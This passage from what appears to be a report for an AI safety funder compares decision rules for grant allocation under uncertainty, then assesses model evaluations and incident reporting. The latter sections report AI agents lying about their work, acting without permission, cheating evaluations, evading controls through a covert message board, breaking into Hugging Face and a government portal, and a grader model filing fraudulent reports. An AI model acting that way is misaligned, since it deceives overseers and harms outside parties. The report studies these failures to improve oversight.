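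They might still need to argue about how likely licensing is. If the chance of a treaty stays at 10%, testing is the best investment until the chance of licensing reaches 50%, security is best from there to about 53%, and license review staff is best above that. A change of party in Congress could easily move someone's estimate from below 50% to above 53%, and testing and license review staff have little in common.

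### Splitting the budget

Real boards can divide their money. Suppose this one puts 80% into security and 20% into inspection hardware, and each investment's payoff is proportional to what it receives:

- Light regulation: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.0, a regret of 7 − 4.0 = 3.0
- Strict licensing: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, a regret of 9 − 5.2 = 3.8
- International treaty: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8, a regret of 10 − 6.8 = 3.2

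The worst regret falls only from 4 to 3.8, because the hardware reduces regret under a treaty but increases it in the other two futures. With 20% of the budget in hardware, licensing has become the future with the most regret. Reducing the hardware share to one-eighth lowers the worst regret to 3.5, the lowest that any mixture of these two investments can reach.

The 80/20 split has a worst payoff of 4.0, so a board following maximin would still prefer security alone. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the split's expected value is 4.64, below 5.4 for security and 6.0 for testing.

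All of this assumes the last dollar does as much good as the first, which is rarely true. A field's first few grants usually go to its best people and most obvious gaps. With diminishing returns, the case for splitting the budget becomes much stronger, even for someone who cares only about expected value. Suppose each investment's payoff grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so that a quarter of the money buys half the full payoff, and the payoffs add up. The 80/20 split then has an expected value of 5.4 × √0.8 + 1.6 × √0.2, or about 5.5, slightly more than the 5.4 from security alone.

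Under the same assumption, the division with the highest expected value gives each investment a share proportional to the square of its own expected value. The shares are about 44% for testing, 35% for security, 18% for license review staff and 3% for inspection hardware. The payoff of this division is at least 8.0 in every future, while that of security alone never exceeds 6. Someone who trusts the odds completely would therefore still choose a fairly robust portfolio. The rules' recommendations differ most when a board has to put its whole budget into one investment.

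Some investments have the opposite problem and do no good below a minimum sum. If inspection hardware needs a laboratory that costs a fifth of the budget, an eighth of the budget would buy nothing, and the 3.5 above would be unattainable. The board should ask grantees about such minimums before relying on any formula for small shares.

### Info-gap analysis

A board may have a best guess about the odds but not trust it very far. Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed at the Technion in Israel, is meant for this situation. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* defines an info-gap as the disparity between what one knows and what one needs to know to make a reliable decision. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, the method grew out of work on the reliability of mechanical structures and measures how wrong the data and models can be before a design stops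 giving an adequate result. It can also be used to assess whether the decision could exploit a favorable surprise.

In the example, the board starts from its estimate of 60%, 30% and 10% and requires an expected value of at least 5. An investment's robustness is the largest number of percentage points of probability that could move between futures, in the most damaging direction, without taking its expected value below 5. For testing, the most damaging move is from light regulation, where it scores 7, to a treaty, where it scores 3. Each point moved lowers testing's expected value by 0.04 from its starting level of 6.0, so testing can withstand an error of 25 points. Security can withstand any error, because its payoff is at least 5 in every future. The other two investments fail at the starting estimate. If the board raises its requirement to 5.5, security also fails at the starting estimate,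 while testing can withstand an error of 12.5 points.

Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, makes two criticisms of the method. The first is that its robustness model is a simple case of Wald's maximin, so it is less novel than its supporters have suggested. The second is that the model is local, because it starts at the estimate and works outward. Sniedovich concludes that the method cannot deal with the severe uncertainty it is supposed to address. If the board's 60% for light regulation is badly wrong, a tolerance of 25 points around it may offer little protection.

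A defender can reply that the board needs a starting point, and that it is useful to know how wrong its best guess can be. This seems right for a guess the board partly believes, but if the members made up the 60% just to fill in a form, they would learn more by looking at the whole table.

### The steps of robust decision-making

In robust decision-making, the RAND method that Robalino and Lempert used, analysts choose among options by working through a series of steps, often several times, rather than by applying a single formula.

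They begin by framing the choice. For the foundation, the goal might be to lower the chance of catastrophe, and the options are possible grants. The uncertainties include the governance regime and how many companies adopt a new security measure. The hardest part for AI safety is writing down how a grant would reduce risk.

Testing the options against many futures turns the example's three columns into hundreds or thousands, because "strict licensing" could mean a one-week or six-month review by an agency with fifty staff or a thousand.

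Analysts then look for the conditions in which an option fails, a step called scenario discovery. They mark each run as a success or a failure, and an algorithm searches for a short description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes. A common algorithm, the patient rule induction method, trims thin slices off the range of each input, keeping the trims that raise the concentration of failures among the remaining runs, until it has a small "box" of conditions. For a security grant, the box might be "fewer than a third of companies adopt the measures, and a new generation of models arrives every four months". Analysts have to balance accuracy against simplicity, since a description with twelve conditions may fit the runs perfectly but be too complicated to use in a meeting.

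Robalino and Lempert did their study before these algorithms were available for the purpose, so they first identified the five of their thirty inputs most closely related to mid-century emissions. Four concerned obstacles to the spread of new technology, and the fifth was the damage from climate change. They then compared regret across all ten pairs of these inputs. A carbon tax alone did best when the obstacles and the damage were both small, and the combination of tax and subsidy did best otherwise. They found the combination robust largely because it had little regret even where the tax alone was better, while the tax alone had a lot of regret where the combination was better.

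A board can do a crude version of this by hand. In the fictional table, the case for security depends most on its payoff of 5 under light regulation. If that payoff fell below 3, a board following maximin would switch to testing, while a board following minimax regret would stay with security until it fell below 1. The 5 assumes that companies will adopt protections no law requires, so that is the assumption to investigate.

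Once the analysts know where an option fails, they revise it. An older RAND method, developed to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War, has terms for the possible responses. An assumption is "load-bearing" if the plan would fail without it. Planners can take shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to break, or prepare hedging actions for when it starts to break. They also choose signposts, which are events that show whether the assumption is breaking. For the security grant, a shaping action might be to sign an agreement with two companies before paying for the work, and a hedging action might be to design the tools so that a government laboratory could also use them.

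Finally, the analysts compare the trade-offs. For example, they might show how likely licensing would have to be for one option to overtake another. They can also keep searching for futures that would overturn their findings. Robalino and Lempert ran a search algorithm for counterexamples during most of the time they spent writing their paper, and it found no plausible ones.

Many organizations can't afford to build the models that the full method requires. Researchers are developing quicker versions that rely on expert judgment. With a spreadsheet and two days, a board could frame the choice, vary the payoffs and revise its weakest grants, but it would miss failures caused by combinations of conditions nobody thought of.

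### Whether to use probabilities at all

Supporters of expected value object that rules that ignore probabilities waste money on unlikely futures. By choosing security over testing, the board gives up 0.6 of an expected 6.0, or 10%. With the 80/20 split, it gives up nearly 23%. Maximin and minimax regret would give the same answers if the chance of a treaty were one in ten thousand. In practice nobody includes futures that far-fetched, but leaving them out requires a judgment about probability.

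The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't settle the probabilities, but he would have policymakers make their best estimate and use it anyway: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) quote this advice in *Tough enough?* and set out the main worry about it, which is that the policy that looks best on someone's best estimate may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other probabilities that the evidence also allows.

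The fictional table shows how this could happen on a board. Suppose one member accepts the original odds and another thinks licensing is twice as likely as light regulation, with a treaty still at 10%. On the second member's odds, license review staff has an expected value of 6.2, security 5.7 and testing 5.4. The first member would choose testing and the second would choose license review staff, which is worth only 1 if light regulation continues. Both rank security second. They could agree on security today without settling who is right about Congress, giving up 0.6 in expected value on the first member's odds and 0.5 on the second's.

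Robalino and Lempert had the same kind of agreement in mind. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert argues that these methods can repair "fractured conversations" among experts, decision-makers and the public. *How to think about an uncertain future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the approach from a funder's perspective. It argues that expected value calculations work well for comparing global health charities backed by good evidence, but are often the wrong tool for decisions about the long-term future.

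When nobody knows the odds, the board could give every future the same probability and compare expected values, but the ranking would then depend on how it divides up the futures. With one-third each, security has an expected value of 5.7, testing and license review staff have 5.0, and inspection hardware has 4.0. If the board lists three versions of light regulation instead of one, light regulation gets three-fifths of the weight, and testing and license review staff rank first with 5.8 against 5.4 for security. Counting futures above a threshold has the same problem. Merging futures that call for the same investments, as the board did when it drew up its list, reduces this arbitrariness but doesn't eliminate it.

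Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related objection. Robustness often means doing well across most of the plausible sets of odds. Saying "most" requires measuring how large one group of these sets is compared with another, and such a measure looks very like a probability. Anyone who has probabilities over sets of odds can then average them into a single set, as Savage argued long ago. In the example, a board that gave equal weight to every possible set of odds would in effect give each future a one-third chance. That puts a treaty at 33%, well above the AI Futures Project's range for its own plan.

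One possible reply is that if the evidence is too thin for any one set of odds to be correct, the measure isn't a probability that a given set is correct, so the averaging argument fails. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is. They think a rule that counts futures is harder to defend, because exactly one of the futures will happen.

They do find a good argument for satisficing, by treating each plausible set of odds as a voter. In plurality voting, each voter backs only the option with the highest expected value on its odds. If every possible set of odds gets a vote, license review staff wins the fictional example with about 30% of the vote, followed by testing with 26%, security with 23% and inspection hardware with 21%. In approval voting, each voter backs every option that is good enough. If "good enough" means an expected value of at least 5, every voter backs security,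 50% back testing, 50% back license review staff and about 31% back inspection hardware.

Approval voting is less vulnerable to vote-splitting. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine an electorate in which 60% prefer a mixed climate policy and 40% a tax. If someone replaces the mixed policy with two slightly different versions, its supporters split their votes and the tax wins, although nobody has changed their mind. A board could cause the same problem by listing "security for large labs" and "security for small labs" as separate options.

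### Regret and the list of options

Minimax regret has a similar problem, because regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a fifth investment to the example, a safety team inside one unusually willing company, with payoffs of 13, 2 and 1. The best payoff under light regulation rises from 7 to 13, so security's regret there rises from 2 to 8 and becomes its worst. Testing's worst regret is still 7, under a treaty, and the new option's worst is 9. The board would now fund testing instead of security, even though it has learned nothing new about either and does not choose the added option.

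For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold to the regret measures that RAND analysts typically use. A fixed threshold also fits catastrophic risks better. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, regret would be zero because no option would have done better, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. RAND's researchers defend regret measures by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. A board that answers to donors has reason to care about that, but it matters less than whether the money reduced the risk.

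Nobody has good evidence that one of these approaches leads to better long-term outcomes. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the methods are recent and the decisions play out over decades, so existing studies mostly examine how people use and perceive the tools. A sensible compromise is for a funder to collect the odds its members and advisers actually hold and calculate expected values across that range. If one investment has the highest expected value across the whole range, the board can fund it without agreeing on the odds. If the best investment changes within the range, the board should give more weight to investments that clear a fixed threshold in every future on the list, and record how much expected value it is giving up for this protection. If it is giving up more than 10 or 15%, it should probably ask whether it believes its own odds more than it has admitted.

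### Four questions for each practice

None of these rules can rescue bad payoffs, and for real AI safety work nobody can measure the payoffs to the nearest point. A board can more usefully find out why a practice would score high or low in each future. Four questions cover most of this:

1. Who can use its output without legal power? Under light regulation, a finding matters only if someone chooses to act on it, such as a company, a customer, an insurer or a journalist. License review staff score 1 in the example because no company has to let them in.
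2. What would a licensing authority need from it? An authority that refuses a license may have to defend the decision in court. It would need results that others can reproduce and staff who do not depend on the applicant for their income. Work that satisfies a company's own engineers may fall well short of this.
3. What would a treaty partner need from it? A rival government will assume that the other side might cheat. It would need evidence that it can check for itself, and the state under inspection would want to provide that evidence without giving away its secrets.
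4. What would make its value zero or negative? Every payoff in the example is zero or more, but a real investment can do harm, for instance if a weak test persuades people that a dangerous model is safe. More money would then make things worse, so the board needs to know which conditions would cause the harm and whether it could stop the grant in time.

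## Assessing model evaluations

In the fictional example, company-run testing scored 7 under light regulation and 3 under a treaty. Whether real evaluations would score similarly depends on how people turn test results into judgments about risk, a process that can go wrong at every step.

### From a threat to a judgment about risk

Evaluators start with a threat, meaning a particular way a model could contribute to serious harm, and choose a set of tasks to represent it. They then try to draw out the model's full ability with good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts, because a careless test can make a capable model look weak. After they score the results, someone has to infer from the score how much harm the model could do outside the test.

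Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) took these steps, at unusual expense, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They studied the threat that AI models might help a beginner make a virus from its known genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks, from measuring liquids accurately to growing cells and producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without human help in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. To draw out the models' ability, the researchers gave participants four hours of training in using AI and used versions of the models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did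 not know which group had produced them.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group reached 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled the tasks. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

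Hong and colleagues' finding of no significant difference does not show that there is no danger. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 250 people in each group. The participants also may not have got the best out of the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The researchers warn against treating their results as a worst case.

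The participants spent over 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and AI companies had released newer models by the time the results came out in February 2026. But physical trials can correct false impressions from cheaper tests. AI models were outperforming experts on written biology questions, and few people would have guessed from those scores that beginners with AI would do no better at the core tasks than beginners without it.

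### Capability, behavior and safeguards

The biology trial tested capability, meaning what a model can do for someone who wants to use it. Behavior tests check for things a model tends to do unasked, such as lying about its work or exceeding its instructions. Safeguard tests check whether filters, monitoring and access controls would stop people, or the model itself, from using a dangerous capability. A board should distinguish these three kinds of test when it scores a grant, because who uses each kind depends on the regulatory regime.

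| What the test examines | Light regulation | Strict licensing | International treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Companies learn which protections a model needs | The authority learns which models to review | Each state checks that the other is within the limit |
| Behavior | Companies avoid selling an unreliable product | Possible grounds for refusal | Useful mainly to each state's own regulator |
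| Safeguards | Companies fix holes before criminals find them | Evidence that the company meets its license conditions | Little use between rivals, because a state that holds the weights can remove the safeguards |

Capability tests are useful under light regulation, strict licensing or an international treaty. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, concludes from such tests that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human help. The framework required stronger safeguards at that level, so the finding changed the conditions of release. Four weeks later, tests of behavior stopped the release of a different version.

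### The release that OpenAI canceled

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that it was better than the company's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The second fault was closely related to one of the model's strengths. The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

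No law required OpenAI to run these tests or act on the results, so evaluations can be useful without legal force, at least when the company wants to know the answer. OpenAI also didn't have to decide how much deception is too much, because it could compare the model with the previous one.

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Customers dislike an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. That reason would have been weaker if the model had been honest, obedient and dangerously good at biology. The decision also followed a summer of reports about misbehaving AI agents and came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Zeff calls it a rare case. The delay was also short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Canceling a release does not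 by itself stop a company from using the model for its own research.

A funder could reasonably give behavior tests a good score under light regulation if the leading companies are as careful as OpenAI was here. In Greenblatt's Plan E, where there is almost no safety effort, the same tests would be worth very little.

### Why capability is getting harder to measure

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses capability as a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to each model's results to predict its chance of success from the length of the task. In simplified form:

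P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, b sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one-half. A model with a horizon of two hours therefore completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models' time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

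If that rate continued for a year, 27 hours would become about 270, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Timing two experts on each of fifty tasks that long would take 27,000 hours, around 13 years of one person's work. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less. Over a three-year grant, the same trend would mean ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, so a fixed set of tasks that the foundation paid for next month would probably be too easy long before the grant ended.

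Evaluators have difficulty measuring judgment as well as performance on longer tasks. They can check automatically whether a program runs, but not whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to measure judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues see improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but an evaluator who used only tasks that can be checked automatically would overestimate how close AI is to doing research alone.

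The scores also depend on choices the evaluators make. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 also changed, from 109 days to 89.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined a different weakness, the measurements of how long tasks take people. METR had treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact. Allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon measured at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though ErnestScribbler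 could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for its harder tasks.

Even an accurate time horizon is easy to misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

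A funder can rely on the trend in evaluation scores more than on any single score. The trend is enough for planning, because the board mainly needs to know that models are improving fast. A licensing law would need more reliable individual scores, since an official has to decide about a specific model.

### What outside testers can see

An outside tester's findings depend on what the company lets the tester see. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to read the model's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. METR judged this unlikely but found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), though METR had to take much of this information on trust.

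Access has widened since then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a four-week pilot study, with the companies' participation, of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded outside evaluators access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The Japanese article *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access* (Akinai, 2026) reports that in October the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

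METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic under both the old terms and the new ones. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues in eight main claims that the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

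Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance will not last if the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every few months, so a board shouldn't treat the review as a finding about Anthropic's next model.

METR had greater access when it reviewed another part of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low as of July 15, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can check little of the reasoning behind this dispute. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day,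 that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it described what was missing.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can end any authority METR has over it whenever Anthropic chooses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Such ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

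Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who reports to a regulator that can punish the bank. METR can only publish, but publication has some force, and METR would hardly have said that Anthropic might have crossed the company's own warning line if it merely wanted to please Anthropic. METR's staff are also learning how to work inside a frontier lab, a skill that the White House accord's new auditors will need and that a government agency would struggle to teach quickly.

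### What a licensing authority would need

The dispute over the early-warning threshold would matter far more if a license depended on it. Anthropic now sets its own thresholds, and its August report lists new ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A licensing authority that let applicants choose their own thresholds would have little power to refuse them, although revising a threshold can be sensible when the old one no longer reflects the danger.

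Agreeing on a threshold will be hard. OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before they take AI past certain shared limits, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. But it has not specified the limit or how to pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Suppose a law set the limit at a time horizon of 40 hours. A model measured at 27 hours would seem to pass, but with ErnestScribbler's range of 12 to 62 hours, the applicant and the authority could each hire an expert to defend the answer they preferred. A workable law would have to fix the task set, the human comparison and the effort spent on drawing out the model's ability, and establish who wins when the result is uncertain.

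The rule on who must prove a model safe or dangerous could decide most cases. Noisy tests favor release if officials must prove danger to a high standard, and refusal if the company must prove safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an exchange about this rule. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had complained that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would make it extremely hard for the government to block a company's systems.

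The authority's testers would need to be independent of the applicant and have a legal right to see the model, the training records and the evidence a company would rather redact.

An authority that decides before a model's release would have no evidence from public use. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Without that evidence, the authority's testers would have to learn more from the tests themselves or recommend a limited release first.

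### Tests that rivals could share

Two governments with a treaty would have much less reason to trust each other than METR had to trust OpenAI. If the treaty limited how capable a model may be, American and Chinese inspectors could each write half of the test. They could exchange digital fingerprints of their tasks beforehand, so that each side could later prove it hadn't changed its tasks without having to reveal them in advance. The model's owner would then run the test on an isolated machine in its own country while both teams watched, and only the score would be released. Each task could be used only once, because the owner would have seen it.

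This protects the model's weights, but a government could still cheat by submitting a weaker model than its best or by training the model to fail. Inspectors could check for the second by examining how the developer trained the model, but the developer may want to hide those methods. This problem would be smaller under Kokotajlo's Plan A, since companies would publish nearly everything about their training, but severe under a treaty that kept algorithms secret. Testing for weapons skills is also difficult, because a good set of tasks would reveal its authors' knowledge to the other side.

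Simpler measures might be easier to agree on. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Two rivals could calculate it on newly written text without sharing training secrets. But predicting text well is only weak evidence that a model poses a particular danger, and later training can make a model much more useful as an agent without improving its perplexity.

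Most current evaluations would need substantial changes before a treaty partner could rely on them. People who know how developers can rig a test would be valuable immediately, because their first job would be to design tests that a hostile government couldn't rig.

### False assurance and what is worth funding

Evaluations can do harm by making dangerous models look safe, even when the evaluators are honest. Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and METR thought this might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. METR also noted some mild misbehavior that the assessment had missed. Research on reading models' internals may eventually help, but for now a behavior test that finds no problems still leaves considerable doubt. Testing can also be dangerous itself. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging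 Face.

Without evaluations, though, nobody would have had the evidence to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and a licensing authority would have to refuse models on suspicion or approve them on request. Failures are more informative than passes. A model that lies to its users in a test has shown that it can lie, while one that tells the truth may be honest or may have recognized the test. Evaluations do harm mostly when people treat a pass as proof of safety.

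A funder can reduce that harm through its grant terms. Grantees should state in advance how large an effect they could detect and what result would count as a failure, and companies should agree not to advertise a pass as a certificate. If a company that controls access refuses to let a grantee publish bad results, the funder should probably stop paying for the work.

The science of testing and the testers are the parts most likely to keep their value, followed by the testers' access. Better methods for timing human experts, catching deliberate underperformance and stating uncertainty will work on models that don't exist yet. Testers can move from a nonprofit to a regulator or a treaty inspectorate, provided some of them have no financial ties to the companies. Individual benchmarks lose their value within months, so a funder should treat them as a running cost and pay for new tasks in small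 batches.

The biology trial's estimate of how much AI helps was out of date almost immediately, but its blinded design and its 6.6% success rate without AI would help someone plan a larger trial of current models.

Testers' access is the least secure of the parts of an evaluation that last, because a company can withdraw it. The foundation could pay lawyers to turn the arrangements at Anthropic into a standard contract, with a fixed notice period before access ends, limits on redaction, and a clause that lets a public authority take over from the company in deciding what testers may see.

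## Assessing incident reporting and crisis preparation

In late May, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a team at the company noticed related misbehavior, but its observations did not reach the people who might have stopped the break-in.

Incident reporting requires six steps to make anyone safer. Someone must detect that something has gone wrong, classify it by type and severity, and notify people who can respond. Investigators must then find the cause and share the lesson with others who could make the same mistake. Finally, developers must change what they do.

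### Where the reports of 2026 got lost

Detection depends on monitoring the right activity. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) points out that it also needs clear responsibility for responding and a culture in which employees can raise concerns early. On June 19, an OpenAI agent instructed to research medical spending got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by August 12, after a review of billions of old agent runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. This timeline comes from documents tabled in Australia's parliament and summarized in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

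The process took 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He had a good case, but the longest delay came before OpenAI's security team had documented the breach.

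OpenAI's main problem before the Hugging Face break-in was classifying incidents correctly. On July 4, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day, fixed the flaws it had found, and let the company's cybersecurity evaluations resume. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of this response did not realize agents had been using the service as a message board, as another team had seen in May. They therefore treated the incident as a faulty service and missed the evidence that models were evading their controls. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on. Staff moved quickly once an alert on July 19 led them to the right explanation, and OpenAI notified Hugging Face and the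 public on July 21.

Notification can fail at the receiving end too. OpenAI sent its Medicare email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Staff at Services Australia saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily sweep. They began checking the report after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on September 15. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, which may have made the message seem less urgent. A phone call to the agency's head of security would probably have saved several days.

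An investigation is more believable if the investigators don't work for the company. After the July break-in, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and those agents were often unreliable.

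OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, although METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the redactions it pointed out. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again and that this had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

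One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates American air crashes, and wanted a law to require this for incidents above a set severity. This seems right for serious cases. METR could describe what the agents did but not whether OpenAI's remedies would work, which matters more to people a future incident could harm. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants investigators to assess the remedies. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic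 facts.

Other developers can learn from an incident only if someone discloses it. In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed this publicly and promised a reporting framework (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The framework appeared within two weeks. It is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold cases (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026).

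By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and the company had found or disclosed them months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag this. This case is useful to any company that trains agents with automated graders, because a grader that overlooks cheating may reward it.

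OpenAI changed its practice by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improving its grading, and extending its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. The list of cases can't yet show whether these changes worked. Few of the cases are recent, but OpenAI took months to find many of the earlier ones and may not have found other recent ones yet. The latest dates from October 6, when a model working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports. The number of published cases also depends on how hard a company looks, so a board should not assume that a company with no published cases is safer.

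### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have all adopted reporting rules for the most capable models.

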